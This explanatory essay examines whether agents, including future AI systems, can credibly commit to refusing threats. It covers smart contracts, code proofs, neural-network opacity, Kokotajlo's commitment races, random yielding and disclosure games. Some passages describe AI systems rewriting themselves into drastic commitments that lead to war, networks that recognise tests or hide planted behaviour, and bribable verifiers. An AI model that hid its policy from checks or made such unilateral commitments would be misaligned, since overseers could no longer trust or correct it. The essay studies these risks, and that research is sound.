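A smart contract is a program that many computers on a blockchain run, and they must agree on the result. If its code allows no changes, even its author can't change it. Such a contract could hold the deposit that a target forfeits by yielding. Unlike the third party in Schelling's house-buying example, it can't accept a bribe.

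However, the contract needs information about whether the target yielded. It can register a payment on its own blockchain, but not a cash payment or a political concession. If someone has to report these, the target can bribe that person instead. Sun and colleagues point out more generally that a commitment may be fully credible even when its inputs are false.

A contract can avoid this by carrying out the action itself. Suppose the target puts its money into a contract that can pay only a fixed list of recipients. Anyone can read the code on the blockchain and see that it controls the money, so the threatener doesn't need attestation. But the target may have other money or be able to borrow some, so to make a refusal credible, it has to show that it has no other way to pay. A promise to pay is easier to make credible. The hitchhiker in the desert could put $1,000 into a contract that pays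 the driver when a reliable source confirms their arrival, and it wouldn't matter what else the hitchhiker owned.

Users of a smart contract still have to trust the system that runs it. Sun and colleagues explain that the operators who order transactions can see others' pending transactions and insert their own first. An attacker might also stop a message from reaching the contract in time. In 2023, most real systems relied on monitoring and penalties because cryptographic guarantees were too expensive. Sun and colleagues warn that penalties work badly when a single violation can bring an unusually large gain, and mention a $20 million loss caused by someone exploiting such an imbalance.

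### Owners who override their programs

The owner may have little reason to interfere with the program until a threat arrives. Yielding instead of refusing would then save the owner 90, so a lock that costs 50 to break isn't enough. The threatener therefore needs to know both whether the owner has already overridden the program and how much it would cost to do so.

An owner may not even have to change the program. Sun and colleagues describe two cars at a crossing that follow a shared signal. When the signal tells one car to stop and the other to drive with caution, the second would gain a point by driving fast. Two programs that inspect each other might agree to obey the signal, but an owner could modify the car so that it misreads "caution" as "fast". The program would still follow its rule faithfully, so a check of its code would find nothing wrong. (Sun and colleagues' other solution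 is to destroy more than one point whenever a car disobeys, which again requires someone to detect the disobedience.)

The owner could hand the decision to someone with different incentives. *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä's survey of how future AI systems might make credible commitments to each other, lists this as a possible approach. The standard example is a manager whose only job is to keep the company in a market, whatever that does to its profits. Such a manager will fight a new competitor even if the owners would rather share the market. But competitors have to believe that the owners can't replace the manager or change the job, so the original problem returns.

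Leskelä also considers simple automatic devices, whose operation outsiders can understand completely. The Soviet Union presumably built nuclear control systems that could retaliate on sensor readings with minimal human involvement, but it told outsiders little about them, which defeated much of the purpose. A device that nobody can override also can't account for circumstances its designer didn't foresee. Leskelä notes weather anomalies have caused near-launches of nuclear weapons. A target that locks itself into refusing will likewise refuse when it has misunderstood a harmless message.

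### New versions, successors and earlier arrangements

A program that can rewrite itself may pass every check and later change into one that gives in to threats. The target could forbid changes, but then it couldn't repair mistakes. Alternatively, the installed program could accept a new version only with a proof that the new version still refuses every threat. For some small programs, the owner could provide such evidence without revealing the code. *Coinductive Proofs of Regular Expression Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (2025) presents a tool for proving that two secret text patterns match exactly the same messages. A target whose filter was such a pattern might use a similar method to show that a rewritten filter caught the same threats as the old one.

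If the owner can update the program freely, evidence about it loses value over time. Suppose the first four links each hold with 95% probability, and there is a 1% chance each month that the owner replaces the program with one that yields. The probability that the whole chain holds falls below two-thirds after 20 months. The threatener can ask for fresh attestation just before making a threat, but the owner could still replace the program between the threat and the reply.

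Restrictions on one program also don't bind other programs. A target might build a successor, transfer its money to it and leave the old program running. Every statement about the old program would remain true, but that program would have no money left to pay or protect. Locking the money in place prevents this better than inspecting the program does.

The target may also have changed something relevant in its surroundings before it disclosed its code. Leskelä observes that ruling this out would take a lot of effort, even for someone who could search an agent's entire internal structure. For instance, a target might leave money with a lawyer and instruct the lawyer to settle any demand that the program refuses. This would cost the target almost nothing if no threat came and save it 90 if one did, so a threatener has good reason to suspect such an arrangement. Leskelä thinks it would be impossibly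 strict to require an agent to reveal every relevant fact about its surroundings, because even small differences in what two agents know can matter.

### Letting someone else check

A threatener who lacks the skill to verify all this could rely on a third party. Leskelä imagines AI systems that can't understand each other jointly building a much more powerful system to judge whether their commitments are sincere. If they all help build it, none of them can easily bias it in secret. The new system would not have to punish anyone, so agents that would never submit to a common ruler might still accept it. One person who replied to the essay asks whether building it would create a singleton, a single agent that dominates all the others.

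It's also unclear how powerful the judge would have to be. Leskelä points out that humans still can't fully explain the nervous system of a tiny worm with 302 neurons, although their own brains have billions. Another reply questions the comparison, because researchers know which of the worm's neurons connect but may not know how strong the connections are. The judge could know every connection strength in an artificial network. The resources needed would still be a problem, because the judge is worth building only if the agents gain more from credible commitments than they put into it.

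A less demanding possibility is a network of verifiers. Suppose A can judge B because they share some components, and B can judge C because they have a long history together. A and C can then make agreements through B even though they don't understand each other. Such trust weakens as the chain gets longer. If each judgment is 95% reliable and any error makes the result worthless, a chain of eight judgments is less than two-thirds reliable.

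Several verifiers who examine the same target can strengthen the evidence. A verifier that correctly classifies 90% of refusers and 90% of other targets provides a likelihood ratio of nine, barely more than the eight needed to deter a threat when 20% of targets are refusers. If two such verifiers make independent errors and agree, their combined ratio is 81. But if both rely on the same chip maker's signature, a forged signature would mislead both, so the second verifier adds much less.

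Verifiers can also be dishonest. In the threat game, a yielder would pay up to 10 for a false certificate that prevents one threat, and more if it prevents several. Sun and colleagues warn that mediators who certify the contents of private AI models have a reason to take bribes, because no single agent can prove that they cheated. A threatener who relies on a certificate therefore needs some reason to think the verifier would lose more from being caught than it could earn by selling false certificates.

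### Readable weights are not a readable policy

All these checks are harder to use when the program is a neural network. Anyone who has the weights can calculate the network's reply to a particular message, but could read every weight and still not know whether some other message would make it pay. A proof about a short program can begin with the line that returns "refuse", but a network with 32 billion weights has no such line. Its reply depends on billions of multiplications, and changing one word of the message changes many of them. Inspection may also miss behavior that somebody planted deliberately.

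Weights alone may not even determine the reply to one message. Solberg explains that the results of calculations with rounded decimals can change with the software and with how many requests the machine processes together, and one different token can change everything after it. Sable avoids this by using a version of the network that calculates only with whole numbers, but that version's most likely next token matches the original's only 86.3% of the time. If the target tested the original network but proved runs of the whole-number version, the test results might not apply to the version that was proved to run.

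For a large network, it is now possible to verify which program produced a reply, but not the program's policy. FlashProve can show that a secret network with 400 billion parameters produced a particular reply, while Berrang and colleagues can prove how a secret system will always behave only if it has at most a few million states.

Networks might become easier to understand. Leskelä mentions the argument that many different models can perform a task equally well, so some are probably simple enough to read. But Leskelä doubts that this extends to generally intelligent systems that have to compete with others. Dividing a network into modules may not help, because an agent could use trustworthy modules in untrustworthy ways. Later AI systems might redesign themselves to be more transparent if this brought them better bargains. Credible commitments would then be rare at first and become more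 common.

Several replies to Leskelä's essay are more optimistic. One suggests that two agents who can't interpret each other's code could still run it in imaginary situations where it could betray the other side. Another argues that examining a network may turn out to be easier than hiding intentions in it. Its writer had once thought that self-modification and successors made such examination pointless, but later came to think that checking a network's behavior could be enough if the agent first committed itself to using that network, for example through a blockchain.

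Fixing the network in advance deals with later changes, at least for money that only the network can release. Others must still rely on tests to judge whether it will refuse demands, and the network must not be able to recognize those tests. A few random tests might be enough against random demands, since a network that yields to at least a third of demands would refuse eight in a row less than 4% of the time. But a threatener with a copy of the weights can try thousands of demands in private and send one that the network would pay.

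## Does a verified refusal put an end to threats?

Suppose all these checks succeed. The threatener has read a valid proof that the target refuses every threat, and knows that the program controls the response and that the owner can't override it. The threatener would now lose 5 by making a threat, and won't make one if it responds to the evidence. But the proof protects the target only by changing the threatener's decision, and some threateners may have already fixed their decision or may decline to read the proof.

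### When both sides have committed

Imagine a mayor with embarrassing secrets who has a hypnotist make him incapable of giving in to blackmail, and broadcasts the session. Nobody can break the hypnosis, so blackmailers leave him alone, and his successors get hypnotized too. On the night of a later election, the winner receives a video of the local crime boss under hypnosis. The hypnosis compels the boss to blackmail the new mayor whether or not the mayor can give in. If the mayor still visits the hypnotist the next morning, both are certain to lose.

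We can write this conflict as two small programs for each side. A player's program either ignores the other program or runs it before deciding. Each cell gives the threatener's payoff and then the target's:

| | Target always refuses | Target refuses only if that would prevent the threat |
|---|---|---|
| **Threatener always threatens** | −5, −100 | 10, −10 |
| **Threatener threatens only if the target would yield** | 0, 0 | Neither program halts |

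When a fixed program meets a conditional one, the player with the fixed program gets the result it wants. Two fixed programs produce the worst result, and two conditional programs never reach a decision because each keeps running the other. A time limit would stop this, but the result would then depend on what each program does when time runs out.

Each side wants to run a fixed program and wants its opponent to run a conditional one. In the game of Chicken, which has the same structure, two drivers head straight for each other, and each hopes the other will swerve.

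This suggests that the target and the threatener are in symmetric positions. A commitment to refuse or to threaten helps only if the other side looks at it and backs down. A commitment to threaten therefore doesn't help against targets who have already settled their policies. If a share *q* of them would yield, threatening everyone brings 15*q* − 5 on average, while checking first and threatening only the yielders brings 10*q*, which is at least as much. So if the target says it ignores commitments to threaten because responding would reward them, the threatener can give the same reason for ignoring the target's proof.

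### Does refusal have an advantage?

Some defenders of FDT think the target can break the symmetry by asking why the danger exists. A driver swerves to avoid a boulder rolling down a hill, because nobody set it rolling to make drivers swerve. But someone might make himself as unresponsive as a boulder because he expects people to get out of his way. If people refuse to move for anyone who does this, nobody gains by it.

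But threateners then have a reason to look like natural boulders. They could also send a subordinate who has no authority to change the terms, much as a company can have complaints handled by staff who can't grant refunds. A target with this policy has to find out how the threatener came to be committed, and reading the threatener's current program may not reveal that history.

Targets may also have an advantage in numbers. If many targets face the same threatener, each refusal makes blanket threats less profitable and so helps protect the others. But committed threateners help each other too. In the threat game, blanket threats remain profitable until more than two-thirds of targets are refusers, whereas refusing stops being worthwhile once a tenth of threateners threaten everyone. These thresholds favor threateners because a target loses 100 in a clash and a threatener loses only 5. But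 a threatener can always get 0 by doing nothing, and one that threatens everyone takes losses until enough targets give in.

Those losses may be smaller than they look. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that following through can earn a threatener a reputation for ruthlessness, as in the mafia, and make later threats more credible. If that reputation were worth more than 5, the threatener would go ahead even if it was certain of a refusal. The essay tentatively suggests that the effects on a threatener's reputation would be bad in most cases.

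### Threateners who would rather not look

A threatener can do better if it cannot see the target's policy, because a commitment it cannot see does not deter it. A target that knows the threatener cannot see its policy, and expects a threat, will yield, and the threatener gets 10 instead of 0.

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, studied games in which one player can give up some payoff to run the other's program before choosing. In one example, the second player does best by choosing left whatever the first player does, and the first player's best reply gives the first player 2 and the second player 1. If the first player always runs the program, the second player can commit to right instead, and the first player's best reply then gives the first player 1 and the second player 2. The first player is then worse off for being able to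 run the program, even if running it doesn't reduce their payoff.

They found a similar effect in the Threat Game and in Chicken. If someone pays the first player enough that looking is always worthwhile, the equilibrium that favors that player disappears. A target might therefore want to pay threateners to read its proof. But in our threat game, a threatener that expects 10 from staying ignorant won't give that up for a small fee if it can bind itself not to look.

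A threatener that refuses to read the proof has to convince the target that it hasn't read it and won't, which is hard if the proof is public. Refusing to read it works only against a target that can still change its policy. If the target bound itself before learning of this tactic, the threatener just loses 5 by staying ignorant.

### Commitment races

Each side therefore has a reason to commit first. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their actions and don't care how their options came about. These agents threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless protecting their reputation matters more. The agent that commits first can thus largely control what later ones do.

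Kokotajlo considers an agent too late to commit "first" once it has learned about the other's commitment and started to take it into account, so the order doesn't necessarily depend on clock time. An agent that wants to avoid being too late has to commit while it still knows little, including about whether its commitment is a good one.

In Kokotajlo's main example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies severely. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The Nash solution picks the division that maximizes the product of the players' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each player the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain.

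Suppose the two systems have ten barrels of oil to divide, and the second can use only five. The Nash solution gives them five each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first 6⅔ barrels and the second 3⅓, which is two-thirds of the most that each could use. If each system has committed to the rule that favors it, they demand 11⅔ barrels between them. Years later they meet, learn about each other's commitments and go to war. Even if each can prove its commitment, the proof comes too late for the other to back down.

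Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may commit before they are wise enough to see this danger, because each benefits individually from committing sooner, though they would benefit collectively from learning more first. To the objection that threats and costly fights are rare among people today, Kokotajlo answers that AI systems could make drastic commitments just by altering their code, and could more easily convince others of them. If so, better methods of verification could make the race to commit worse, because committing first gives a larger advantage when others believe the commitment. Kokotajlo isn't certain that the problem is serious.

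*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that each agent avoid simulating the other until it has committed. Within days, its author reported a possibly fatal flaw. The author now defends only a weaker claim, that the proposal can keep a small overlap between the two sides' demands from leading to disaster.

### Yielding at random

A target that always refuses loses 100 whenever it meets a threatener who can't be deterred. It can reduce this loss by sometimes giving in, as long as it does so rarely enough that making threats isn't worthwhile.

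The idea is easiest to see in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects, both get nothing. Suppose the second player considers $5 fair but is offered $4. Always accepting would encourage low offers and always rejecting would forfeit the $4, so the second player can accept with a probability just below 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5, and would do better offering $5. For the same reason, the second player would accept an offer of $1 with a probability just below 5/9.

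In the threat game, the corresponding probability of yielding is just below one-third. A target that yields 33% of the time gives the threatener an expected payoff of 15 × 0.33 − 5 = −0.05, so a threatener who knows this and responds to it makes no threat. If a threat comes anyway, the target loses about 70 on average, instead of the 100 it would lose by always refusing. This policy remains worthwhile until about 14% of threateners threaten everyone, compared with 10% for always refusing.

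The improvement is modest because the threatener loses so little by following through. If the threatener lost 90 instead of 5, the target could yield almost 90% of the time and still make threats unprofitable. But the target has to know the threatener's payoffs to choose a safe rate. If the threatener really loses only 2, the threshold is one-sixth, and a target that yields 33% of the time gives the threatener about 2 per threat on average. Threateners therefore have a reason to exaggerate how much a refusal would hurt them. A target that knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs can't safely yield at all.

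Random yielding is also harder to verify than plain refusal. If a target claims that it always refuses, a single payment disproves the claim. If it claims to yield 33% of the time, no single response can disprove it. A target that actually yields 40% of the time gives the threatener an expected payoff of 1, but the threatener would have to see around 200 responses, on average, before either 33% or 40% became eight times as likely as the other.

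A threatener who can read the program can check the probability directly, but the owner might still ignore the random draw or repeat it until they get the result they want. Public randomness can prevent this. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) note in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* that it lets outsiders verify that players followed an agreed lottery. For example, a public source could draw a number between 0 and 1 after each threat, and the target could promise to yield only if the number is below 0.33. Anyone could then check each response against its number, so the threatener would no longer need a long record of past responses.

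### Why the threatener might not adapt

Proposals like this assume that the threatener will adapt to the target's policy. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), DiGiovanni thinks that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, but that several of the usual arguments for this are overconfident. One such argument is that an agent can simply settle on a fair demand and reject other offers more often the more unfair they are. DiGiovanni calls this the Fair Policy.

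The Fair Policy solves the problem if nearly everyone adopts it. DiGiovanni doubts that they would. Two agents may endorse the same decision theory and still model a situation differently, notice different evidence about each other or take different shortcuts in their calculations. They may also have learned to bargain against different opponents, and the best strategy depends on the opponent.

The Fair Policy could also work if the other agent chose its best response to it. But an agent that follows the policy avoids making its own choice depend on the other's, since that would leave it open to exploitation. DiGiovanni asks why the other agent should be any more willing to adapt. The other agent may reason that many agents give in to unconditional demands, and so make one.

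Some people think agents can avoid commitment races by being updateless, which means keeping to the policy they would have chosen before learning anything that weakens their bargaining position. They could then think for as long as they liked without losing anything. DiGiovanni accepts that this might prevent careless commitments, such as those of an agent that never considered a fair compromise. But if two updateless agents each ignore the other's demands, they are back in a game of Chicken in which both choose at once. Each will refuse to swerve if it initially expected the other to swerve, and nothing guarantees that they started with the same expectations.

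Yudkowsky has suggested a way for agents with different ideas of fairness to settle. Each starts from the outcome it considers fair, then makes a series of offers, each worse for itself and slightly worse for the other side. They eventually meet at an outcome that is somewhat wasteful but better than fighting. Neither gains by starting with a more selfish idea of fairness.

DiGiovanni imagines an AI called Clippy that is confident its opponent, Friendly, will back down. Clippy may reject this procedure because agreeing to it would make conflict less dangerous and so encourage Friendly to demand more. Friendly could promise to demand no more than it would have if Clippy had rejected the procedure. But to verify that promise, Clippy would have to know what Friendly would have done in a situation that never arose, which is harder than checking what a program does with a given demand.

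### Should a refuser publish its proof?

So far the target has published whatever proof it has. If it has a choice, the threatener can also learn something from silence.

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analyzed what happens when people can prove what they know. Suppose that the quality of sellers' goods is spread evenly between 0 and 100, that proving it costs nothing, and that buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If every seller kept quiet, buyers would pay 50, so sellers with quality above 50 would prove it. Buyers would then pay the remaining silent sellers 25, so those above 25 would prove their quality too. This continues until only the worst sellers gain nothing by proving their quality. Economists call this process unraveling, and it leads buyers to treat silence as a sign of the lowest quality.

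In the threat game with 20% refusers, unraveling takes one step. Refusers publish proofs to avoid losing 100, so the threatener knows that every silent target is a yielder. If 75% of targets are refusers, the threatener leaves silent targets alone and nobody has to publish anything. But if refusers publish proofs anyway, the yielders lose that protection because they are the only silent targets left.

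Unraveling can fail if proof is expensive, since a refuser facing a single threat would pay at most 100 for it. It can also fail if some refusers can't prove that they refuse. Suppose 90% of targets are refusers but only half of them have proof. Of every 100 targets, 55 are then silent, and 45 of those are refusers, so the threatener leaves all the silent targets alone, including the ten yielders.

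The ability to prove things may even hurt the agent who has it. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) examines cases where the informed party would rather not reveal everything, such as a worker whose employer would pay no more than necessary if it knew the worker's situation. In some equilibria, the informed party does worse than it would with no evidence to show.

### Proofs that reveal other secrets

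A refuser may also withhold proof because it would reveal something else. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, describe two countries on the brink of war over some territory. The first offers a division, and if the second rejects it, they fight. The second country knows whether its army is strong, but the first doesn't. The second could let inspectors in to prove its strength, but they would also discover which of two places is its weak point. The first country would launch a surprise attack if it had the inspectors' report, but it wouldn't attack on a guess, because it would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one.

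A strong country therefore keeps the inspectors out. If the first country thinks strength is unlikely enough, it offers too little, and the two go to war whenever the second country is strong. Publishing source code carries the same risk for a target, since the code may contain passwords or show how much the target values what is under threat. A zero-knowledge proof would keep the code secret, but current methods handle only small systems.

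DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional. Each player submits a device that reads the others' devices and then decides what to disclose and how to act. The second country's device could admit inspectors only if the first country's device will accept a fair division and leave the weak point alone. If a player submits any other device, the rest punish it and disclose nothing to it. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that such devices can support any payoffs the players could reach together, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure against opponents who punish it and keep their information private.

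DiGiovanni and Clifton's proof uses devices that recognize only particular other devices, which makes them as fragile as CliqueBot. They therefore also built a version from programs that run each other, based on ε-grounded FairBot. Each program discloses and cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε, so an opponent can exploit it slightly. When ε is 1%, a player who submits a different program gains at most about 2% of the game's largest payoff.

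Opponents have to read a device's code to know its conditions, and they might find the secret there too. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of both agents in a sealed environment where they can inspect each other completely. The copies report only the decisions and any information the devices agreed to disclose, and the environment erases itself if a copy tries to send out anything more. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither existing institutions nor the AI systems of 2023 were transparent enough for this. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also warns that requiring agents to reveal their strategies or source code may be impractical.

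### When being readable helps both sides

Being readable is most useful when distrust is the only thing preventing cooperation. In Kovařík and colleagues' main example, Alice has $100,000 and can let a company's AI manage it. If the AI cooperates, Alice and the company each gain $25,000. If it defects, the company takes everything, including the profit. If Alice can't check which the AI will do, she keeps her money in the bank.

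Now suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to run the AI's code and see what it will do. In one equilibrium, the company makes the AI defect 7% of the time, while Alice checks five times out of six and otherwise trusts the AI. She gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000. If checking cost $1,000, the AI would defect only 1% of the time, but Alice would check just as often. Kovařík and colleagues proved that in nearly all games of this kind, where both players would gain if the second could commit, simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both when it costs little enough.

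In other games, simulation can make both players worse off. Kovařík and colleagues imagine two people who could start a business and earn 100 each. The second would protect their share with a four-letter password. A wrong guess would send the first to jail, so without simulation the first doesn't try to steal the money, and the business goes ahead. If the first can easily simulate the second and learn the password, the second expects to be robbed and never joins the business. In games where one player's gain is always the other's loss, only the player who runs the simulation can benefit.

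A target of threats may resemble either Alice's AI or the owner of the password. It wants the threatener to know that it will refuse, but other facts about it could help the threatener find a demand its policy doesn't cover.

### When verified commitments conflict

If both sides have verified commitments that are incompatible, the players may still be able to make the clash less harmful. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how the players act that leaves each of them at least as well off as before, whatever they would otherwise have done. For example, two countries that would have fought over a territory could instead hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of winning as the war.

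*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) applies this to programs that read each other. Two people want to meet in one of three time slots. One prefers the first slot and the other prefers the second. Each gets 3 from meeting in their preferred slot and 1 from meeting in either of the others. Each expects the other's program to give way to a fixed demand, so both submit fixed demands and they never meet. Renegotiation programs first work out what the original programs would have done. If the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. In this case, the two people would meet in the third slot. Under fairly weak assumptions about what players believe, neither player has a reason to avoid such a program.

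Sauerberg and Oesterheld look for improvements that need less transparency. In their example, two countries dispute a seaway and may each send a navy. They first choose in a token game, which has no direct effects, and then carry out the action or lottery they agreed on for that result. If both choose the navy in the token game, they are only sometimes required to fight. Every other result is also at least as good for both countries as the same choices would be in the real dispute. Others only need to observe whether the countries keep the agreement, not how they make decisions. But the improvement is guaranteed only if both countries choose in the token game as they would have in the real dispute.

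In the threat game, when a committed threatener meets a target that has proven it will refuse, the threatener gets −5 and the target gets −100. They could agree to take 0 each instead, but then the threatener would lose nothing by making a threat and might gain. To keep threats unprofitable, the threatener would still have to lose 5 while the target lost nothing. The threatener has no reason to accept this if it makes targets more willing to refuse. The target would have to show that it would have refused even if refusing still meant losing 100, which is the kind of promise DiGiovanni considers difficult to verify.
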